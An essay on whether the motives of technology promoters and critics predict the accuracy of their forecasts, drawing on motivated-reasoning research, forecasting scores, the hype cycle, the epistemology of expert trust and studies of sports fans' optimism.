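# Do the motives of a technology's promoters and critics predict the accuracy of their claims?

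## What it means for a motive to predict accuracy

People who build, fund or campaign for a new technology make many of the public predictions about it. They usually have a stake in what they predict, meaning that they gain or lose something (money, status, a career, a cause) depending on whether others believe the prediction or whether it comes true. Critics can have stakes too. For example, a columnist known for debunking a technology loses status if it works. Listeners often discount a prediction once they learn of the speaker's stake. Whether they are right to do so depends on whether people with a stake have made worse predictions than people without one, and on what else distinguishes the two groups.

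A motive predicts accuracy when there is a statistical link between having the motive and being right or wrong. Suppose the founder of a robotics company announces that its delivery robot will go on sale in 2028, while an engineer with no connection to the company expects 2031. The founder owns a fifth of the shares, which will rise if investors believe her, but we can infer almost nothing from that alone about when the robot will be ready. We also need a record of other cases. If founders' dates have typically been too early, and outsiders' dates for the same products have not, then knowing that the speaker is a founder improves our guess, much as knowing a driver's age improves an insurer's guess about accidents. Such a pattern doesn't explain why founders' dates are too early. To decide how much to discount this particular claim, we would also need to know how much more likely the founder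 is to name 2028 if it is true than if it is false.

### Deception, motivated reasoning and selection

The founder may be engaging in deception, which means stating something she does not believe. Her internal schedule might have the robot on sale in 2031, but she says 2028 because she is raising money in the spring.

The founder may also sincerely believe in 2028, partly because she wants it to be true. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda's classic review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes the goal of reaching a correct conclusion, whatever it is, from a "directional" goal of reaching a particular one. According to Kunda, people with a directional goal still try to be rational. They search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion they want, sometimes combining them into new theories, and they draw the conclusion only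 if they can assemble a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't notice that their wish steered the search and that a different wish would have turned up different memories. In Kunda's example, a person who wants to do well academically recalls more past successes than failures and works out a theory of why her personality suits her to study. The founder might likewise remember the two components that arrived early and treat the one that slipped by a year as a special case.

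Motivated reasoning has a limit, because people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", in Kunda's words, and strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. If that is right, motivated reasoning should have the most influence where evidence is thin, as it is for the launch date of an unfinished robot. The founder's date should also move towards the engineer's as test results come in.

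A stake can also favour accuracy, since a founder who misjudges her schedule may run out of cash. Kunda reviewed experiments in which researchers gave people reasons to be accurate without giving them a favourite answer. In one, by Philip Tetlock and Jae Il Kim, subjects who expected to justify their judgements predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately than other subjects, and were less overconfident. In related experiments, expecting to justify oneself reduced bias only when people learned of the requirement before they saw the evidence. Some biases persisted despite every incentive, and in one case accountability made people's judgements worse because they thought harder about irrelevant information. So we also can't safely assume that a founder with her own money at stake has thought her claims through, and unlike the subjects in these experiments, she has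 a preferred conclusion.

The remaining link is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who enters the group, and it can arise without lying or wishful thinking. Suppose a large number of engineers each make an honest guess at when delivery robots will go on sale. Their guesses form a bell curve centered on the right date, with a standard deviation of three years. Only those whose guess is more than three years too early (about one in six) find the prospect exciting enough to start a company. The average founder will then be about four and a half years too early, even though the engineers as a whole were unbiased. Likewise, if the one in six with the latest dates become the technology's public critics, the average critic will be about four and a half years too late.

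Critics of motivational research raised a version of this point in the 1970s. They argued that people might draw self-serving conclusions merely because those conclusions fitted what they already believed, and that every experiment up to then could be explained this way. Some theorists concluded that experiments could not settle the question, at least for how people explain their own successes and failures. Kunda thought the dispute had lasted because researchers had neglected the mechanisms by which wishes might affect reasoning, and she set out to identify them. The worry is stronger for technology, where people acquire founders' shares because of what they believe rather than at random.

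A researcher with the right records could tell the three links apart. Deception produces a gap between public and private statements, which can show up in internal schedules, emails that surface in lawsuits, and what the founder does with her own money. (Selling shares is weak evidence, since people also sell to pay taxes or spread their risk.) If her private date is also 2028, she is sincere, and the researcher then has to find out whether the belief or the stake came first. If an engineer published the same early date years before founding anything, the link is probably selection. If her dates moved earlier after she received shares, and she learned nothing new in the meantime, it is probably motivated reasoning. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that assign the stake at random, because prior belief then has no influence on who holds it.

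A listener who only wants an accurate date might not care why a forecast is two years early, but the reason affects which remedy would work. Penalties for false statements would deter a liar but would not address selection, where people bought shares because they already held the belief. Taking away their shares would not change their minds.

### Knowing more and leaning one way

The main difficulty in comparing people who have a stake with people who don't is that those with a stake often know more. A founder has seen the test logs and supplier contracts, while an outside engineer may have seen only a demonstration video. If founders turn out to be more accurate than outsiders, their stake may still have made their claims less accurate, because their knowledge could have outweighed its effect. For the same reason, a tendency to predict dates that are too early doesn't show that founders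 are less accurate than outsiders.

Some arithmetic helps here. Call the forecast date minus the actual date the error. A forecaster's bias is her average error over many forecasts, and her variance is the average squared distance of her errors from that average. (The standard deviation, or spread, is the square root of the variance.) Each error is then the bias plus a deviation. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared, and a cross term that averages out to zero because the deviations do. Hence:

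mean squared error = bias² + variance

A promoter's forecasts might be two years too early on average with a spread of one year, while an outsider's might have no bias but a spread of three years.

| Forecaster | Bias (years) | Spread (years) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter, taken at her word | −2 | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Unbiased outsider | 0 | 3 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Promoter, with two years added | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
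| Promoter, with five years added | +3 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

Even without correction, the promoter's forecast is more accurate than the outsider's, and it would remain so until her bias passed about 2.8 years. Once the listener adds two years to her dates, her forecast is far more accurate than the outsider's. A listener who ignored it because the promoter owns shares would lose the best information available. But the correction has to be about the right size. A cynic who adds five years ends up with a slightly less accurate forecast than someone who asked only the outsider.

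The listener has to estimate the two-year bias from a record of earlier launches. With only four launches, the uncertainty in that estimate raises the corrected score from 1 to 1.25, which is still excellent. But this assumes that the bias stays the same from one product to the next, and it may change if a founder who was financially comfortable last year is desperate for cash this year.

Averaging nine outsiders whose errors are independent cuts the variance from 9 to 1, which matches the corrected promoter. Real outsiders read the same news, so their errors are not independent and the gain is smaller. Averaging nine promoters who all share the two-year bias only improves the score from 5 to about 4.1, because averaging reduces scatter but not shared bias. Outsiders as a group can therefore be a better guide than promoters as a group, even when each promoter is a better guide than each outsider.

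Many forecasts are probabilities rather than dates, and the usual test of these begins with calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for her other percentages. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the founder gives each of ten products a 90% chance of going on sale on time, the engineer gives each 40%, and six go on sale on time.

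- The founder scores (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33.
- The engineer scores (6 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.16) ÷ 10 = 0.28.

The sceptic scores better than the promoter here, but both score worse than someone who said 50% every time. Someone who said 60% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.24. A forecaster with inside knowledge could do better still. If they gave 80% to five of the products, of which four succeeded, and 40% to the other five, of which two succeeded, they would be just as well calibrated and would score 0.20. Measuring calibration alone would miss this ability to tell which products are more likely to succeed, which is the advantage that people close to a technology are most likely to have.

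### The hype cycle

So far the promoter's bias has been a single number, but it may well vary over the life of a technology. The best-known claim about how it varies is the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. Expectations rise quickly to a "peak of inflated expectations" after a technology first appears. They collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when early users report poor results, then climb more slowly to a plateau as ordinary users find out what the technology is good for. Linden and Fenn (2003) wrote *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* for Gartner's clients, and offered the curves as a "scorecard to separate hype from reality" and an aid in deciding when to adopt a technology. If the curve were reliable, readers could correct for bias by discounting promoters' claims at the peak and critics' claims in the trough.

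The evidence for Gartner's hype cycle is poor. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For tidal power, solar panels and a method of generating electricity from gasified coal, they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and urged the company to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the curve in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies. They thought the general notion of hype was worth keeping, though not necessarily the hype cycle itself, and suggested looking for hype within older models of how technologies mature.

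Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed two decades of Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* concludes that the predictions held up "Not that well". In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), Mullany gives examples from the first chart, including object-oriented programming, which became so common that nobody remarks on it, and "emergent computing", which vanished from public view. Speech recognition looked nearly mature in 1995 but took decades longer.

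Later work gives slightly more support to the idea that hype cycles occur. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, describe a study by Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels it covered. But they also criticize research for doing little more than confirming that hype occurs, and users of the model for being inconsistent about whether the curve measures expectations or only visibility. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, still calls the evidence mixed. It describes a simulation in which expectations, media attention and technical progress reinforce one another and overshoot. The simulation shows that such a curve could arise, but not how often it does.

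Gartner now describes a passage of three to five years as common and adds that some innovations "fall off along the way". With that much latitude, few histories could contradict the curve. The curve also doesn't show whether claims about a technology were accurate. A burst of news coverage shows only that people were talking about the technology, which can go through a frenzy and a slump and still arrive on the date its promoters gave.

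### What a fair test needs

To test whether motives predict accuracy, someone has to record all the claims before the outcome is known. People remember the spectacular failures and the lucky hits, and a founder who predicted four different dates can always point to whichever was closest.

Both groups also have to answer the same question. Founders often announce a target date they could meet if everything went well, while an outside engineer gives the date that seems as likely to be too early as too late. Comparing these dates would show a bias even if both people held identical beliefs. The event needs a definition too, because "on sale" might mean ten robots in one suburb or ten thousand across a country.

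The test also needs a comparison group of people who had no stake and made their forecasts at the same time. If founders and unconnected engineers both predicted a date two years too early, the task was hard for everybody and the founders' shares don't explain the error. Ideally the comparison group would know as much as the founders, but such people are hard to find. Former employees and engineers at firms that considered the same product and decided against it come closest, though they have stakes of their own.

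Finally, the sample must not consist only of failures. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, illustrates the problem with racehorses. Even if most Triple Crown winners ate more oats than vegetables, we couldn't conclude anything about oats without checking what the losers ate. The book's study of speculation therefore covers 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including ones that never set off a bubble. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and Armstrong, 2018) likewise starts with 51 major innovations, then tests for bubbles in the shares of the companies behind them.

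Goldfarb and Kirsch describe the online toy shop eToys, which investors valued at $7.7 billion in February 2000. That was more than Toys "R" Us, which took in as much in a single day of 1999 as eToys did in the whole year. The chief executive of eToys, Toby Lenk, said the company was losing money on purpose to build its brand. It shut in March 2001. Lenk had an enormous stake in his claim, and the claim was badly wrong. But companies across the dot-com sector, including Amazon, told the same story about getting big fast. A rule of disbelieving anyone who profits from that story would have been right about eToys and wrong about Amazon.

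Writing about hype often fails to meet this last condition. Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Behind Technological Hype?* blames inflated forecasts on professional incentives and on ideology, with environmentalists promoting electric cars and libertarians promoting cryptocurrencies. Its evidence is largely a list of disappointments. The US National Science Foundation forecast in 2001 that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015, but the market for its most-hyped materials was still far below $5 billion when the essay appeared. These are real misses, but the essay does not compare them with forecasts by people who had nothing to gain, or with promoters' forecasts that came true. It also declared some disappointments too early. It cited Tesla's many years of losses as a sign that enthusiasts were ignoring the economics of electric cars, but Tesla made its first full-year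 profit in 2020.

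## How much a speaker's motive should count against a claim

Listeners usually hear a promoter's claim years before anyone can check it, so they have to decide how to weigh the promoter's stake in the technology. Logic teachers tend to warn students to ignore such stakes, while philosophers who study how people learn from experts tend to advise considering them. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because the logic teachers are asking whether an argument is sound and the philosophers are asking how far to trust someone's word.

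### Why a motive can't refute an argument

*Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, describes the genetic fallacy as the mistake of judging a claim solely by where it came from. A claim's history may be informative, but it need not settle whether the claim is true.

In a circumstantial ad hominem, someone dismisses a position because self-interest supposedly lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that pollution from their factories is within the legal limit. Critics may reject the studies as self-serving, but the measurements could still be sound.

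In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) explains why logicians object to judging a claim by its speaker's motive. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and neither depends on who is speaking. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive is unflattering, but we can't conclude from it that her position is wrong.

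The writer C. S. Lewis called the habit of explaining an opponent's error before establishing it "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor named Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's example, a man does his accounts and comes to believe that he has a large balance at the bank. Nobody can find out whether this is wishful thinking by studying the man's wishes. Somebody has to work through the sum, and if it turns out to be wrong, we can then ask what led him astray. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis insists that you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a further remark, that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons for their beliefs and their opponents only with causes. Promoters can do this to critics as easily as critics do it to promoters. ("He has built a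 career on being unimpressed.")

Lewis's advice works for the bank balance because the listener can do the sum. If the man kept his statements in a locked drawer, the listener would have only his word, and could sensibly ask whether he is careful with money and whether he is trying to borrow some. Many forecasts about technology are similarly hard for listeners to check. The founder of the robotics company has seen test logs that her audience has not, so her audience has to consider her carefulness and motives as well as her argument.

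### Five ways to choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the number of other experts on each side, assessments of the two by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in deciding whom to believe. Goldman presumes that much of any expert's case consists of "esoteric" statements, meaning ones whose truth the novice can't judge. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman considers this inference delicate, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

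Counting experts is only useful if they are at least partly independent. Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no support for his claims. A second expert's agreement adds support only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Ten investors who all repeat the same founder's launch date therefore count as one source. Credentials raise a similar problem. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs those experts consider fundamental.

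Goldman's claim about interests is modest. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and no other basis for preferring either, she should put more trust in the second. He supports this with a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is large, but we can't tell from it which group was closer to the truth, because the companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that they had good reason to expect would do well. Goldman also worries about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and a novice could not detect this by counting experts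 or checking their credentials. This is a particular danger with a new technology, since many of the people who understand it best work on it.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A claim that only experts can assess today can become one that anyone can check later. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can recognize her expertise without becoming an expert. Often, though, the novice can't get the record. A juror, for example, can't collect the expert witnesses' past predictions.

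### What a promoter's word is worth

Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to analyse agreement between experts, and it works just as well for motives. The ratio is the probability that a speaker would make a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that she would make it if it were false. To update a belief, the listener converts it to odds and multiplies:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × likelihood ratio

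Suppose a listener thinks that a new kind of battery has a 30% chance of working, so the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. A neutral expert says "it will work" for 80% of the technologies that do work and 20% of those that don't. Her endorsement is four times as likely if the battery works than if it doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by 4, to about 1.71, a probability of about 63%.

A hypothetical promoter says "it will work" about 95% of the technologies that will work and 75% of those that won't. If 60 out of 200 technologies will work, she endorses 57 of them, along with 105 of the 140 that won't. Of the 162 she endorses, 57 will work, or about 35%, so her endorsement should raise a listener's belief that a technology will work only from 30% to 35%. She predicts failure for the other 38, of which 3 will work, so a prediction of failure from her should lower that belief to about 8%.

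The table adds a promoter who knows the technology well, a neutral speaker who doesn't, and a committed critic. The critic mirrors the ordinary promoter, predicting failure in 95% of the false cases and 75% of the true ones.

| Speaker | Says "it will work" when true | Says it when false | Belief after "it will work" | Belief after "it will fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
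| Promoter | 95% | 75% | 35% | 8% |
| Well-informed promoter | 99% | 30% | 59% | under 1% |
| Poorly informed neutral | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Committed critic | 25% | 5% | 68% | 25% |

The ordinary promoter's praise is weak evidence, but it still points towards success. It would be evidence of failure only if she were more likely to praise technologies that fail than technologies that work. Klement makes the same point about beliefs in general. Wishful thinking is an unreliable way to form beliefs, as is consulting a magic eight-ball, but even an eight-ball gives the right answer half the time. To argue that a belief is false because of its source, we would need a source that is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such sources are rare. A promoter who praises everything has a ratio of 1 and leaves the listener at 30%,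 exactly where she was before the promoter spoke. (Praise could be a bad sign if, say, a company held press conferences only when it was running out of money, but we would need evidence of that.)

The same holds for dates. Even after correcting for founders' usual optimism, a listener should expect the robot sooner if a founder says "2028" than if they say "2032".

As with launch dates, a speaker's knowledge can matter more than her stake in the technology. A technology praised by the well-informed promoter has a 59% chance of working, compared with 39% for one praised by the poorly informed neutral speaker, because the promoter knows enough to reject most of the technologies that won't work.

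A speaker with a strong leaning usually tells us little, but tells us a great deal on the rare occasions when she goes against it. The promoter's prediction of failure is a claim against interest, meaning that it harms her own stake if people believe it. It lowers the listener's belief slightly more than the neutral expert's prediction of failure does because she so rarely predicts failure, even though she is much worse at telling good technologies from bad ones. Likewise, the committed critic's endorsement raises belief to 68%, more than anyone else's in the table.

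Claims against interest have limits as evidence, however. Klement changes the story of the politician so that her position on gun control costs her campaign donations. We might admire her courage, he says, but it would be a fallacy to infer that she must be right. Her sacrifice is mainly evidence that she is sincere, and sincere people are often wrong. An admission is most useful when the speaker is also well placed to know, as when the founder of a battery company reports that its battery failed a test. The listener also has to identify the interest correctly. An executive who calls this year's model a disappointment may be preparing customers to buy next year's. Similarly, people disagree about whether AI companies' warnings about their own products harm the companies or advertise them.

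### How people respond to an attack on the speaker

*Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) tested whether people discount claims in roughly this way. In its model, a speaker is reliable with some probability, and otherwise is as likely to deny a claim as to assert it, whatever the truth. Suppose a listener is 50% sure that an investment is good, and an apparently reliable adviser recommends it. If reliable advisers are never wrong, the listener becomes almost certain. If she then learns that the adviser has only an even chance of being reliable, her confidence should fall to 75%. Suppose instead that a patient is already 80% sure that he should give up smoking, and a doctor tells him to. If he learns that the doctor smokes, and so has only an even chance of being reliable, his confidence should fall only from 99.9% to 92%. An attack on the speaker should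 therefore matter most to people who know little about the subject.

Oaksford and Hahn gave 32 psychology students 16 short dialogues. In each, one person states an opinion about something a third party has said, and a second person attacks the third party. In the dialogues about a personal stake, a woman has recommended a contractor as the only one in the Netherlands that could handle an enormous job, and the attacker points out that her father-in-law owns the company. Other attacks accuse someone of knowing nothing about cars, or of criticizing statistics when his own are poor. As a control, the researchers included a clearly relevant attack, in which a scientist vouches for her own integrity and the attacker replies that she has twice been caught tampering with results. The students rated how convinced the first person should be after the attack, and then how strongly that person had believed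 the claim at the start.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average belief fell from 0.50 to 0.37. It fell by a similar amount in the contractor dialogues, from about 0.50 to 0.35. When the first person began by strongly favouring the contractor, the students' ratings fell from 0.68 to 0.51, so they treated the family tie as a reason for doubt but not as proof that the recommendation was bad.

The attacks that textbooks call fallacious lowered belief about as much as the control did. But Frans van Eemeren and colleagues, who study the rules of reasonable discussion, had found that people rate such attacks as less reasonable than the control. Both results could be right, since people may think it unfair to shut down a discussion by pointing to a speaker's father-in-law and still think it sensible to trust her less.

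The model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings, but that fit is less impressive because Oaksford and Hahn did not measure what the students thought the first person had believed before hearing the third party. They adjusted those values by hand to fit the initial ratings, and they assumed that the attack cut the chance that the speaker was reliable from 99% to 50%. They also used only one story for each kind of attack. The experiment is decent evidence that people discount in the right direction. It doesn't show whether they discount by the right amount, since nobody knows how often people who recommend a relative's company are wrong, though investors seem to discount stock analysts' conflicted advice only in part. The model also leaves out promoters' bias toward praise. Its unreliable speaker is as likely to condemn as to praise, so her condemnation should count for no more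 than her praise.

### When an argument makes the speaker irrelevant

A listener who can evaluate a speaker's argument has less need to estimate how trustworthy the speaker is. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. Before hearing their arguments, a listener might give the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the listener understands them and finds that the references check out, the geologist has at best a slight advantage. Learning the speakers' credentials doesn't reduce the importance of their arguments in the same way. If two physicists make equally surprising claims and one gives a much better argument, the listener should still believe that one more after learning that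 they are equally qualified.

The technical name for this is screening off, which happens when one fact makes another irrelevant to a conclusion. Yudkowsky's illustration is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and leaves the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time that it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. In the same way, the truth of a claim produces evidence and arguments, and these persuade experts. A listener who already has the argument learns nothing more from the fact that an expert believes it:

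P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

A speaker's motive doesn't matter when readers can check the claim fully for themselves. If a founder publishes a mathematical proof and a reader checks every line, it doesn't matter how many shares the founder owns or whether she found the idea in a disreputable place. Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) mentions the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, and they would accept it just as firmly if a fraud had suggested it.

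Yudkowsky concedes that listeners can never ignore authority entirely, because a better expert is more likely to know about counterevidence missing from the argument, and because judging a step in the argument may take decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on the 2007 essay that speakers rarely give full technical cases to people who can understand them, and that the arguments they do give are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people still rely too much on authority where they could partly judge the argument themselves. A technology promoter's motive remains relevant in at least three situations, even after she has made her case.

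The founder may have chosen which evidence to show. Suppose that a delivery robot passes each trial with probability 80% if it is ready for sale and 40% if it isn't, and that a listener again starts out 30% confident that it is ready. She sees the records of three trials, all successful. If someone picked those trials at random, the likelihood ratio is 0.8³ ÷ 0.4³ = 8, and her confidence should rise to 77%. But if the founder ran twenty trials and picked three that went well, her confidence should barely move, because even a robot that isn't ready would pass at least three of twenty trials more than 99% of the time. The listener can check that the records are genuine in both cases, but she also needs to know how the founder chose them, and the founder's stake is a clue to that.

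Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows what has gone wrong. If you roll two dice, you can't learn anything about the second from the first. But if you know that they add up to 7 and you see that the first shows 6, you can work out that the second shows 1. The three successful trials are like the sum because they depend on both how good the robot is and how the founder chose what to show. Once the listener has seen the trials, learning about either of these should change what she thinks about the other. She could avoid the problem by asking for all twenty records, or by asking the founder to announce in advance which trials will count.

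Evidence can be one-sided even when everyone is honest. One reader of *The Genetic Fallacy* describes a scientist at a drug company who works hard to rule out the side effect most likely to block the drug's approval, and so gives little thought to others. The finding about that side effect is correct, but the drug might still be dangerous. A critic who carefully investigates a technology's failures and never looks at its successes creates the same problem in reverse.

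The listener may also be unable to check the argument. Yudkowsky says that such arguments are just "impressive noises" to her, and that how far she believes them then depends heavily on the speaker's authority. But people often think they can follow an argument when they can't. A reader who replied to the 2007 essay seventeen years later pointed out that popular cranks benefit from this, because they are often better teachers than real experts and are good at finding things that look like flaws to someone without training. Their listeners think they have judged the argument, but they have relied on the speaker's word for the parts that matter.

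Finally, a forecast may rest on private data. When a founder says, "Our tests show that we will be ready by 2028," listeners who can't see the test logs have to take her word for what they show. She may have good reasons to keep the logs from competitors, but an independent auditor could inspect them and report on what they contain. Listeners would still have to trust the auditor, who has less to gain than the founder.

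### Experts with interests of their own

Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, studies what he calls strategic expertise. In these situations, one person knows much more than another because of their expertise, both know this, and their interests differ in a way that gives the listener at least some reason to withhold trust. Car owners are in this position with mechanics, patients with doctors and voters with politicians. Guerrero suspects that people spend much of their lives in such situations, though he acknowledges that there are no good data on this. He also argues that a listener who simply accepts an expert's word in such a situation doesn't gain knowledge, even if the expert knows the truth and tells it, because she could too easily have met someone who misled her without her noticing.

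Making experts disclose their interests sometimes settles how much their claims should count. Guerrero says that if a company pays a speaker to make a claim, and would want the public to believe it whether or not it was true, the listener should give the speaker's word no weight. But most cases are less clear, because nearly every expert has an interest to disclose once we count prestige, power and the wish to be believed. Some of these interests encourage accuracy, since being reliable may be the best way to build a reputation. Disclosure also often tells people what they already know, such as that a car dealer wants to sell cars.

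Guerrero relies more on how experts have behaved. He suggests asking whether an expert has concealed results that went against her, misrepresented her opponents, refused to release her data or methods, or kept repeating claims after others publicly refuted them. He would combine this with her record of success in the field, since honesty and competence don't always go together. These questions apply to promoters and critics alike, and they concern what people have done, whereas a claim about motive is usually a guess about why they did it. The main difficulty is finding the answers. Guerrero thinks that public information about most experts is patchy and unreliable, and that much of it comes from people managing their own image.

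Another approach is to change the speaker's interests. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed. Guerrero recounts that the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines were on one of its flights as the new year began, which gave them a strong reason to make sure the computers worked. Such arrangements need an outcome that everyone can observe, and they can backfire if they reward the wrong one. Executives whose pay depends on the share price, for example, have sometimes committed fraud to raise it. Such arrangements also do more to ensure sincerity than accuracy. A founder who puts all her savings into her company has taken a personal risk, as the airline officials did, but people willing to do that may be the ones who were too optimistic to begin with.

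### When both sides have a motive

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's five sources fail when novices need them most. In the dispute over climate change, defenders of the mainstream view point out that many of its opponents have financial incentives to deceive. The opponents reply that climate scientists depend on grants and on their colleagues' approval. Levy doesn't think these pressures are equally distorting, but he argues that a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust can't tell which side's pressures distort more, because judging this takes detailed knowledge of how the field works. People often answer that a scientist who overturned the consensus would win enormous rewards. Levy responds that gathering the evidence would take years of work and the cooperation of many laboratories, which would be hard to sustain if the rest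 of the field opposed the project. He concludes that people use criteria like Goldman's to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, so the criteria won't help those who began by trusting the wrong people.

This is a powerful objection to the view that finding a motive settles a dispute. We can find a motive for almost any speaker, so having one tells us very little. But motives on opposite sides don't necessarily cancel out. If the promoter and the committed critic in the table judge independently and each say what we would expect of them, their ratios multiply to exactly 1, and the listener stays at 30%. If the well-informed promoter faces the same critic, the listener should end up at about 53%. Both speakers have a stake in each case, but the well-informed promoter's statements are a better guide to whether the claim is true.

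Levy doubts that novices can measure this either, because the two sides often dispute the track records as well. For example, experts still disagree about whether lockdowns during the COVID pandemic did more good than harm. He accepts that some records are easy for anyone to read, but thinks disputes with such records tend not to last. Predictions about technology are often easy to check, at least once the date has passed. Finding out whether a robot went on sale in 2028 is much simpler than adding up all the effects of a lockdown. A patient listener could count how often promoters predicted success for products that arrived and for products that didn't, then do the same for critics. The 95% and 75% in the promoter's row of the table would have to come from counts like these.

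## Sports fans and voters: does wanting an outcome change the forecast?

Counting how often promoters and critics are right would show how far to trust them, but not whether their stake caused their mistakes. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews many results like this. In one study of more than 1,000 soccer fans, 93% expected their own team to win.

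Many of these people were bound to be wrong, but that doesn't show that their wishes misled them. A voter who keeps hearing good things about a candidate may come both to like him and to expect him to win. Other voters may come to prefer a candidate because he seems to be winning. Even a group that is clearly too optimistic may lack information, like people who underestimate their risk of a disease because they don't know what makes someone vulnerable to it. For the same reasons, if founders who own shares in their company are optimistic about it, that doesn't show that owning the shares made them optimistic.

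Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing supporters with neutral people answering the same question, by paying participants for accuracy, and by randomly assigning people an outcome to prefer. Sport suits this work because games have clear winners, fans can't control the result, and bookmakers publish a neutral forecast.

### A season of football predictions

In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) asked National Football League fans to predict every game each week of the 17-week 2008 season. They invited 902 fans, spread fairly evenly across the 32 teams, and 728 answered at least one weekly survey. The analysis covers the 386 who completed at least 14, a cutoff the researchers chose in advance. These fans followed the league slightly more closely than those who dropped out but otherwise resembled them.

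Fans predicted the winner and the margin of each game. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their margins, so someone who was off by an average of ten points earned $1. The best forecaster each week also won a $50 gift card, and a website displayed everyone's earnings.

The fans predicted that their favourite teams would win 69% of their games, but the teams won 50%. According to Massey and colleagues, the predicted share was 77% in the first week, fell to 63% by midseason, and then climbed back to about 70%. The fans were still too optimistic after four months, even though the researchers consider football close to a "best case" for learning from experience, because the feedback is frequent, precise and objective.

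Over the season, the fans' predictions about their favourite team became more closely correlated with the results, while their predictions about other teams did not. They got better at telling which games their team would win, but they still predicted too many wins. Someone who corrected for this bias would have found their predictions more useful in December than in September.

To test whether fans' wishes affected their predictions, Massey and colleagues first compared predictions about the same teams by people who did and didn't support them. Fans were about 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team to win if it was their favourite. The gap was still 16 points after adjusting for the bookmakers' forecast, the team's record and how much the fan knew about the team, so fans weren't just picking good or familiar teams. The bias also extended to teams that people merely liked. It was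 larger in weeks when fans said they wanted a win more, but they gave these ratings after making their predictions, so expecting a win may have made them want it more.

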